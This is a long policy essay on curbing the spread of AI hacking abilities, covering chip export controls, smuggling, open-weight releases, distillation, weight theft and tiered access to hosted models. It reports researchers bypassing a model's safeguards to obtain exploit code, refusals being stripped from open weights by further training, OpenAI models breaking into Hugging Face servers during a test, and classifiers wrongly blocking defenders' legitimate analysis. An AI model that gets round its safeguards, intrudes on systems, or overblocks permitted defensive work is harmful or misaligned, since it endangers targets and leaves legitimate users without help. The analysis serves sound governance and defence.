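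Even if the rule works, its effect may not last. Chan expects the performance gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, but he thinks China's shift to domestic hardware could later leave its industry less exposed to foreign restrictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA also interviewed, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

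### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips reached China illegally through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected shipments. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier produced a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

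Suppose an H100 in a training cluster performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its top speed. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then need about 32,000 H100s for ninety days. Epoch AI's median estimate would be enough chips for twenty such runs at once. But smuggled chips go to many different buyers, who can't link them all together, so they must support fewer frontier training runs than that.

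The methods prosecutors describe are not very sophisticated. In September 2026 they charged a California computer dealer, Greg Lui, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. They allege that he told manufacturers the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports did not then require a licence, and had freight companies send the goods on. One order of 27 servers with H100 chips, worth about $7.6 million, went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official soon afterwards that all 27 had gone to China.

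In March, prosecutors charged three people at the server maker Super Micro in a case involving at least $2.5 billion of servers. They allege that the group used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). Neither set of allegations has yet been proved in court. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, including these cases (Business Today, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*).

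Nuclear inspectors would have found some of this sooner by matching shipments against receipts. Researchers have tried the same comparison for chips using public trade figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with smuggling. Customs figures are much cruder than an inspector's measurements, because countries classify goods differently and some shipments pass through several ports.

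For Chinese companies, renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them in, and it appeared to be legal. The 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold a Chinese company time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. BIS now says that the 2023 wording already covered some of these arrangements, such as data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power.

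The new rule closes much of this gap, at least on paper. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries on the new list. A Chinese company can still rent computing power equivalent to up to about 750 H100s from a provider without triggering the data-centre rule. It can also try several unconnected providers, though training one model across them would be slow and awkward. How restrictive the 750-chip limit is depends on what the company wants to train, which changes from year to year.

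### Why a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

Developers keep getting the same result from less computation by improving network design, choosing better training data, and wasting fewer operations on examples that teach the model little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that these gains in algorithmic efficiency cut the computation needed about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model needs C operations today, a developer could match it t years later with C ÷ 6<sup>t</sup>.

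The table covers a model whose training needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the abandoned diffusion rule. It shows how that requirement would fall at that rate, and how long the training would take on 750 H100s, the most a data centre can provide to Chinese companies under the remote-access rule before its suppliers need a licence. The training times assume 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, as before.

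| Years later | Operations needed | Training time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10.6 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 107 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 18 days |

At first the limit rules out the training run. After three years, a company could complete it within the limit in under three weeks. A single server with eight H100s would then still need more than four years, but after two more years of progress at the same rate, it would need about seven weeks.

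The sixfold rate may not continue, and because it is an average, it may not apply to every ability. The calculation also assumes that everyone learns the new methods, whereas leading companies keep many of theirs secret. But it leaves out improvements in the chips, which would make training even cheaper.

A fixed threshold in a regulation goes out of date for the same reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Less than two years after the diffusion rule appeared, its definition of the most advanced closed models would have excluded several of the best.

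Supporters of chip controls can reasonably reply that the leaders gain from efficiency too. Suppose an American company has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese rival and both use the same methods. Every improvement helps both equally, so the American company keeps its tenfold advantage in effective computing power. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the rival reaches the leader's present level in about fifteen months (log 10 ÷ log 6 years), but by then the leader has advanced too. Controls could preserve this lead indefinitely, even though both companies' absolute ability keeps rising.

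By the same rough arithmetic, each doubling of the gap in computing power adds log 2 ÷ log 6 years, a little under five months, to the time the follower needs, so a control that halves a rival's computing power would delay it by about that long. The delay may be longer, because a country short of chips can run fewer of the experiments needed to find better methods, and might fall behind on methods as well. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability but still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

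A steady lead can be very valuable to a state competing with another, since the side with the better model may find flaws in the other's software first, or repair its own. A lead does much less for the potential victims of a criminal gang. If the gang's model can get into a hospital's network, a better model in a California laboratory protects the hospital only if somebody uses it to strengthen the hospital's defences.

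### Training a model and running one

The comparison so far covers organisations that train their own models. An attacker can instead download a published model, and then needs only the hardware to run it.

Kimi K3 is a demanding example because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each is compressed to four bits, as is common, the weights fill about 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model fits on eighteen of them, or on three standard eight-chip servers with room for its working memory. Those 24 chips are about 3 per cent of what the remote-access rule allows. The attacker doesn't need to own them, since hosting companies rent out such chips or offer the model ready to use. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task.

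The remote-access rule does not affect this customer, because it applies only to companies from countries under an arms embargo, and only above the threshold. A gang in Brazil or Romania could rent 24 chips without anyone needing a licence. So could one in Russia, although sanctions might keep a provider from taking its money. Stricter limits would also affect universities, hospitals and small businesses, which rent the same amounts for ordinary purposes. If smugglers can move hundreds of thousands of chips, any regime seems unlikely to keep 24 from a determined buyer.

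Chip controls do affect the use of models when the operation is big enough. Running one agent against one company takes little hardware, but a state that wants to run many thousands of agents for months needs a large data centre. *Ban the H20*, a guest essay by Somala from March 2025, argues that US rules concentrated on training while leaving China free to buy chips well suited to inference. Reasoning models strengthen that argument because they use more computing power. A shortage of chips could limit how many targets a state attacks at once and how long its agents work on each one, even if its model is as good as anyone's.

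The chip shortage may also have encouraged Chinese companies to release model weights openly, which works against non-proliferation. A company that lacks the chips to serve its customers can publish the weights and let others run the model on their own hardware. Mint described open releases as a way around the chip ban because an American hosting company can buy the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek may be unable to get. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, sees China's open-weight releases as partly an unintended result of export controls. He attributes only about a quarter of the explanation to the controls and the rest to the Chinese government's failure to take the risks seriously. If he is even partly right, export controls aimed at China have made capable models easier for everyone else to get.

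### Checks built into the chips

Because export controls don't track chips after they are sold, some researchers and legislators want to use the chips themselves to help enforce the rules. The simplest proposal is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip less than about 200 kilometres away. If a chip sold to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur were moved to Shenzhen, it could not reply quickly enough to a server near Kuala Lumpur. If it stopped replying, the authorities would at least know which buyer to visit.

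The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require checks of this kind on export-controlled chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes it, calling the mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible and warning that they could reduce trust in American products (SIA, 2026). Its opposition is unsurprising, since its members would lose sales, but some of its technical doubts have independent support.

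*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rates how close twenty proposed mechanisms are to working. Cloud companies could use some of them now. They already keep billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long, and researchers have built software that recognises AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. However, researchers measured that accuracy in cooperative settings, and nobody has shown systematically how well the software works against customers who disguise their activity.

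A more ambitious idea is a meter on the chip that counts operations and stops the chip when the owner has used up a licensed allowance. One design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to shut down essential circuits, and together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case, where it inspects everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but engineers designed those to find faults, and Ansari thinks they would offer the least protection against someone determined to cheat.

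Ansari found no working prototype of such a meter that could support a treaty. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the meter. If a project began now, meters would be widely in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the sixfold rate lasted until mid-2032, which is a big assumption, a single eight-chip server could by then train today's 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model in less than three weeks. The millions of chips already in use would have no meter. The chip industry is now concentrated enough to make a common standard possible, but it might not stay that way until the meters are in place.

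A verification system would also need inspectors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international body that would monitor the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If it tested one device in a thousand and somebody had tampered with a thousand devices, it would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of them. Those odds are useful against a government that wants a secret data centre, because it would have to tamper with a lot of chips. Ansari similarly recommends that designers aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, since they can't make hardware that nobody could break into.

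Such a system would mostly not cover small attackers. Aarne and Petrie expect that malicious actors could still find small amounts of unregistered computing power, and they think ordinary consumer graphics chips could probably be exempt. They accept these gaps because the system is meant to govern the most powerful models, which they consider the most likely source of serious international risk. But they note that someone trying to extract a powerful model from the protected hardware might need to compromise only one device.

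## Published, copied and stolen models

Unlike fissile material, a model's weights can be copied for almost nothing by anyone who holds them. Kimi K3's compressed weights total 1,400 gigabytes, which fit on a single disk drive and take a little over three hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection. Inspectors at a plutonium plant rely on stocktaking to find missing material, but this wouldn't detect copied weights because the sender keeps the original.

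A model's abilities can spread beyond its developer in three ways: the developer publishes the weights, a rival trains its own model on the original's answers, or somebody steals the weights. The recipient still lacks different things in each case, which affects who could use the result in an attack.

### Publication

Publication gives away the most, because anyone who downloads the model gets the finished product without needing the training data, expertise or chips that went into making it. They may still lack an agent framework or the hardware to run it, which for the biggest models means a couple of dozen rented chips. Some skill also helps, because the user has to choose a target, notice when the model is wrong and know what to do with stolen data, though a better model leaves less of this to the user.

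Copies of published models spread quickly. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports more than a billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Hugging Face is the main site for sharing models, and about 40 per cent of new derivatives there (models made by training an existing one further) start from a Qwen model. A developer who regretted a release could take down its own copy but would have no way to find the others.

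The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warns that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A release cannot be undone, but a model becomes less useful to attackers as software makers fix the flaws it can find.

Most safeguards stop working once a model's weights are published. Monitoring and account bans depend on requests passing through the developer's servers. Filters are usually separate programs on those servers, so someone running the model on their own hardware can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the weights and remain after publication, but anyone with the weights and some hardware can change them through further training.

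Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. A Hugging Face search for the usual name for such versions returns more than 8,000 models. Many of them must be variants of the same few originals, and the number doesn't show how capable they are. An attacker might not even need an altered version of Kimi K3. When British and American government testers asked the original model to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), it helped without objecting.

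### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer needs a very large number of that model's answers, a capable model to train on them, chips for the training and people who know how to do it. Criminal gangs rarely have any of these, so it is rival companies and the states behind them that benefit directly. Gangs can benefit too if a rival then publishes its own model's weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models. According to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic said the companies had used roughly 24,000 fake accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to look like ordinary customers.

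Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said on 22 July that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, one of Anthropic's two most capable models. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 six days earlier. In a post quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, Kratsios said the company had an internal platform that let it switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He did not object to ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper models. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said he was considering sanctions.

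Moonshot did not immediately respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded". Sarah Heck, an Anthropic executive, said that Chinese theft of American models created serious national security risks. Anthropic, the alleged victim, competes with Moonshot, which charges much less.

The public evidence is thin. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of proof and that some credited the model's technical innovations. The most suggestive evidence is that K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This makes it likely that Moonshot's training data contained text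 from Claude, but it doesn't show how the text got there, since the web contains a lot of text that people have written with Claude.

The dates also weaken the claim about Fable in particular. Anthropic released that model in June, disabled it on 12 June after a government directive, and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot would have had access to it for a few days in June and about two weeks in July before announcing K3. It might have used that time to refine a nearly finished model, but Fable can't account for most of what K3 can do. If Claude made a larger contribution, it probably came from earlier versions.

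Distillation can only pass on what appears in the stronger model's answers. K3 came close to the leading American models on general tests but scored less than half as high as they did on a test of writing exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of such help. Moonshot may instead have put less work into those skills. But if The Decoder is right, safeguards on a hosted model also limit what a rival can copy from it, and so what the rival can later publish.

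Export law offers little help against distillation. The US government might argue that using a model amounts to receiving its technology, because a user could distil it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, existing rules weigh against that argument because they do not treat merely potential access as a release. For now, American developers mostly have to detect distillation themselves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about attempts in April 2026.

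### Theft

Like someone who downloads a published model, a thief who takes the weights gets the complete model, including any abilities the developer had decided not to offer customers. The thief still needs hardware to run it and may have to write software, since a company that never meant to publish has no reason to make its files work elsewhere. A state's cyber agency could manage this without much trouble. A small gang might struggle to run the largest models, but it could sell the weights or post them online.

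Models have already leaked through people who had permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both models were much weaker than today's leading systems, but the leaks show that a single recipient can make a limited release public.

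Stopping a capable state is harder. In 2024 researchers at RAND listed 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building, and concluded that protection against the most capable states would take years of further investment. One useful defence is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, because the files are so large. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to do this. If a developer let no more than 10 gigabytes a day out without an explanation, a thief would need 140 days to copy a model as large as K3 over the network. This makes the theft easier to notice, but it doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

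A state that stole a leading model would have good reasons to keep it secret, because publishing it would reveal the theft and arm the state's enemies. If it did keep the model secret, the theft would give the model to one more actor, as Khan's sales did with centrifuges. Unlike with centrifuges, though, the state could later lose control of its copy too.

### How export law treats published models

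US export rules generally do not cover "published" technology, meaning technology the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule kept this exemption when it added model weights to the control list. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that many open-weight models would therefore have fallen outside the rule, depending on their licence terms. A developer might have needed a government licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to post them on a public website.

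According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the practical reason for the exemption is that nobody can contain a model's distribution once it is public. American law also has little power over a Chinese company that publishes a Chinese model. In *AI Export Controls*, a study in a Berkeley law journal, Cremean (2025) argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that US agencies have declined to impose substantial ones for this reason.

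Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. There are few such chokepoints. After a release, a government can still restrict access to large amounts of computing power, though that hardly affects a small gang. Before a release, it could require the developer to get a licence to publish, which the United States has tried before with encryption software.

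### The encryption precedent

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. While the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, companies could usually export only weakened versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying values on idle university and research computers. Each additional bit doubles the work, so nobody could have broken the 128-bit version that Netscape sold to Americans this way.

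Export controls on encryption had already begun to fail in 1991, when an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon turned up abroad. The federal government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters also printed the program's source code in books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

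The Clinton administration loosened export controls on encryption in 1996. CEPA's *Curbing Code* cites the Center for Data Innovation's assessment that the controls had made internet users abroad less secure and hurt American companies, with little evidence that they were achieving their goals. Some of the damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

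The government's rules required a licence to post encryption code online, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own program, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the requirement violated his freedom of speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, which left the question open. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech at all, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. A court might well treat weights differently from source code, because a file of trillions of numbers expresses less to a human reader.

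The precedent applies well to models that are already public, because copying them is free, foreign suppliers exist, and a restriction in one country mostly affects people who obey its laws.

The comparison with PGP fits much less well for models that nobody has made yet. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely by himself, using mathematics that others had published, but nobody can train a frontier model that way. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of frontier models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for them. Governments therefore have a good idea of who could make the next one.

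Models also go out of date much faster than good encryption does. By the mid-1990s, freely available encryption was already so strong that nobody was known to be able to break it, so later controls had little left to protect. An attacker with last year's model, however, gradually loses ground as defenders fix the vulnerabilities it can find. It would therefore still help somewhat if developers stopped publishing stronger models, even though every existing copy would remain in use.

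### The dispute over open weights

People disagree fiercely about whether developers should stop releasing open-weight models. In July 2026, while officials in Washington were considering measures against Chinese models, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies accepted that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws.

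An incident that month supported their point. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack and blocked it. The company instead used a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. Defenders who rely on a hosted model can lose its help when they most need it. Developers could reduce this problem by giving vetted security teams less restricted access, but the teams would have to arrange it before an attack.

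Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter a few days later. He disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". There is good reason to agree with him on this narrow point. When outsiders find a weakness in a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can fix it for every user at once, but the developer of a published model can only offer a new version, which an attacker has no reason to install.

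Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers to cheap open-weight ones, although Amodei says he does not want to ban open-weight models as a category. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. In a separate letter, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies were open about their interest. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, and called denying founders access to these models a "tax on intelligence".

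*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published in Tech Policy Press, favours banning models that fail a safety review. It cites the AI journalist Tony Peng's objection that an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers from using the models while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights. The article responds that people say the same about gun laws, which work even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison has some force, because a ban could push dangerous models off the big hosting sites and deter casual users. But seizing a gun leaves one fewer in circulation, whereas a deleted model file can be replaced from any remaining copy.

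The US government has not wanted a general ban either. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Kratsios contrasted the Trump administration with policymakers who had debated banning open-weight models a year earlier. But many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the decisions of Chinese companies and their government matter most.

### Whether the publishers will hold back

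On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI tools for finding software flaws would require a licence. A ministry spokesperson cited the risk that "non-state actors or malicious entities" would misuse the technology, a reason Western officials might also give, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

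The draft also covers the weights and other core technology of large general-purpose models. A model would need a licence if its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranked in the world's top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, but that four, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold.

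However, developers could still publish a lot under the draft. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the draft exempts AI technology that has already entered the public domain, including through open-source release. Companies that want to open-source a technology on the licence list may also qualify for automatic authorisation. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking would probably fall on that list and not under the ban, so its developer might still be able to publish it with little delay. ChinaTalk also points out that companies have a reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final.

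Beijing does not seem to have decided how far to go. In a speech at a conference in July, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, but also for "security and controllability". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against treating his call for openness as settling the matter, because the Chinese government recognises the tension between development and security and insists on having both. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the October draft in a similar way, arguing that Beijing is not stopping the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can.

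Chinese companies have begun to restrict what they release. Ding and Anderson, two journalists who surveyed recent releases in November, report that Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot made similar reductions to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

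Alibaba's restraint is the best evidence against the view that publication will inevitably give everyone every new ability. The company may have acted partly for commercial reasons, since customers who can't download a model have to pay to use it. That would not make the restraint less effective today, but Alibaba could end it when the business case changes.

Reducing a model's abilities is more promising than training it to refuse, because someone who downloads the model would have to teach it the missing skill rather than just remove its refusals. That teaching takes data, computing power and expertise. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this approach by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after a good deal of later training on such text, although they could use the information if someone supplied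 it in a request.

Cyber skills are harder to separate from useful ones. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect". Filtering a new model's training data also does nothing about earlier releases, so an attacker who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro unhelpful can go back to Kimi K3.

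Every company that could publish a comparable model also has to hold back, because a single release is enough to supply everyone. If three such companies decide independently, and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back for a year, the chance that all three do is 73 per cent. With ten companies, it falls to 35 per cent.

In practice the companies do not decide independently. A Chinese rule could hold back several of the leading publishers at once, which would greatly improve the odds, but competition worsens them. Lawfare reports that the day after the US government's June directive led Anthropic to disable its two best models, the Chinese developer Z.AI published GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model without borders. GLM-5.2 was weaker, but the episode shows how a developer can use a competitor's restrictions to promote its own model. As the cost of reaching a given level of ability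 falls, more companies will be able to publish a model at that level, including some in countries that have not agreed to any restrictions.

Restraint by a few publishers could therefore keep the newest offensive abilities out of circulation for a while, but probably not permanently. Z.AI has since tried a more modest approach. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, giving them some time to fix these before anyone could download the model.

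## Restricting who may use a hosted model

A closed model offered through a hosted service is the AI case most like guarded nuclear material, because its holder can refuse customers, monitor their use and cut them off. The holder has one advantage over a nuclear supplier, who can't switch off plutonium after delivering it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* notes that access to a hosted model can remain under "continuing control" after it reaches the user.

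Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. This was true of the encryption controls of the 1990s, but they covered programs that customers received and could pass on. Customers of a hosted model receive only its answers, so that history is a weaker guide here. Restrictions on a hosted model can still fail because someone whom one developer refuses can try another developer or download an open-weight model that may be nearly as good.

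### Checking customers and their requests

The simplest restriction is on who may open an account. Anthropic does not sell access in China, for example, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by Chinese companies. These rules depend on what the developer can find out about its customers. An ordinary customer supplies an email address, a payment card and perhaps a phone number, and someone using a false or borrowed identity can supply all of these.

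Developers therefore check the requests too. They use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read what goes in and out of the main model and block anything that looks harmful. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow kind of request, and if the margin is wide, that request may be harmless. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a range of harmful abilities, is much more serious. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026, but Anthropic had said somebody probably would eventually.

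A filter with a wide safety margin blocks many legitimate requests, because nearly all customers are honest. Suppose a developer receives a million requests about computer security, of which 100 come from attackers. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others would block 99 requests from attackers and 9,999 legitimate ones. Only about one blocked request in a hundred would be malicious. The developer could loosen the filter to block fewer legitimate requests, but it would then miss more of the attackers' requests.

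Monitoring can catch misuse that a filter misses, because a series of requests may reveal a purpose that no single request does. The developer needs records to do this. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for thirty days, a change it said carried "real costs" for its relations with them. If the company finds misuse in those records, it can ban the account and look for others that behave the same way.

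Vetting customers makes filtering easier. If a developer has confirmed that a group of users works in a bank's security department, far fewer than one in 10,000 of their requests should be malicious, so the developer can block fewer of them. This is the reasoning behind access tiers, where a company gives different customers different levels of access.

### Mythos Preview and OpenAI's trusted-access programme

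On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. It gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, under a programme named Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says that more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that participants could search their own code for flaws. In June the company said it was adding about 150 organisations to the original group of roughly 50 (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

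Simon Willison, a developer independent of Anthropic, thought the restriction sounded necessary. In Willison (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, he gives the company's reason, that the software industry needed time to prepare for a model this good at finding flaws. The partners did find a great many flaws. The restricted release also served Anthropic's commercial interests, since it advertised the model's power and gave large customers access first. But it did limit access. Consumer accounts did not include Mythos Preview, so an attacker couldn't reach it by stealing one.

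OpenAI took a different approach with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the programme's three levels of access as of May 2026. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards. Defenders whose identity and work OpenAI had verified got the same model with fewer refusals, so they could analyse malicious software or test whether a fix worked. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also help with penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission).

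A vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use logins that resist phishing (fake messages or websites used to steal passwords). The company had also been careful with an earlier version of the programme when customers came through other companies' platforms, where it knew less about who they were and what they were doing (Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*).

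OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more willing to help than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable, so the public already had nearly all of its ability, behind filters. Anthropic, by contrast, kept Mythos Preview from the public altogether, so outsiders could not reach its abilities with a jailbreak. In June, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted Glasswing partners, both using the same underlying model. Fable's much stronger safeguards were now most of what separated an ordinary subscriber from the abilities of Mythos.

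### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. That Friday, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to the provision of access to them.

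Anthropic could not reliably tell users' nationalities in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone within hours. The letter had not explained the government's concern, which turned out to come from a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

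Accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, described the flaws as minor and already known, and argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models.

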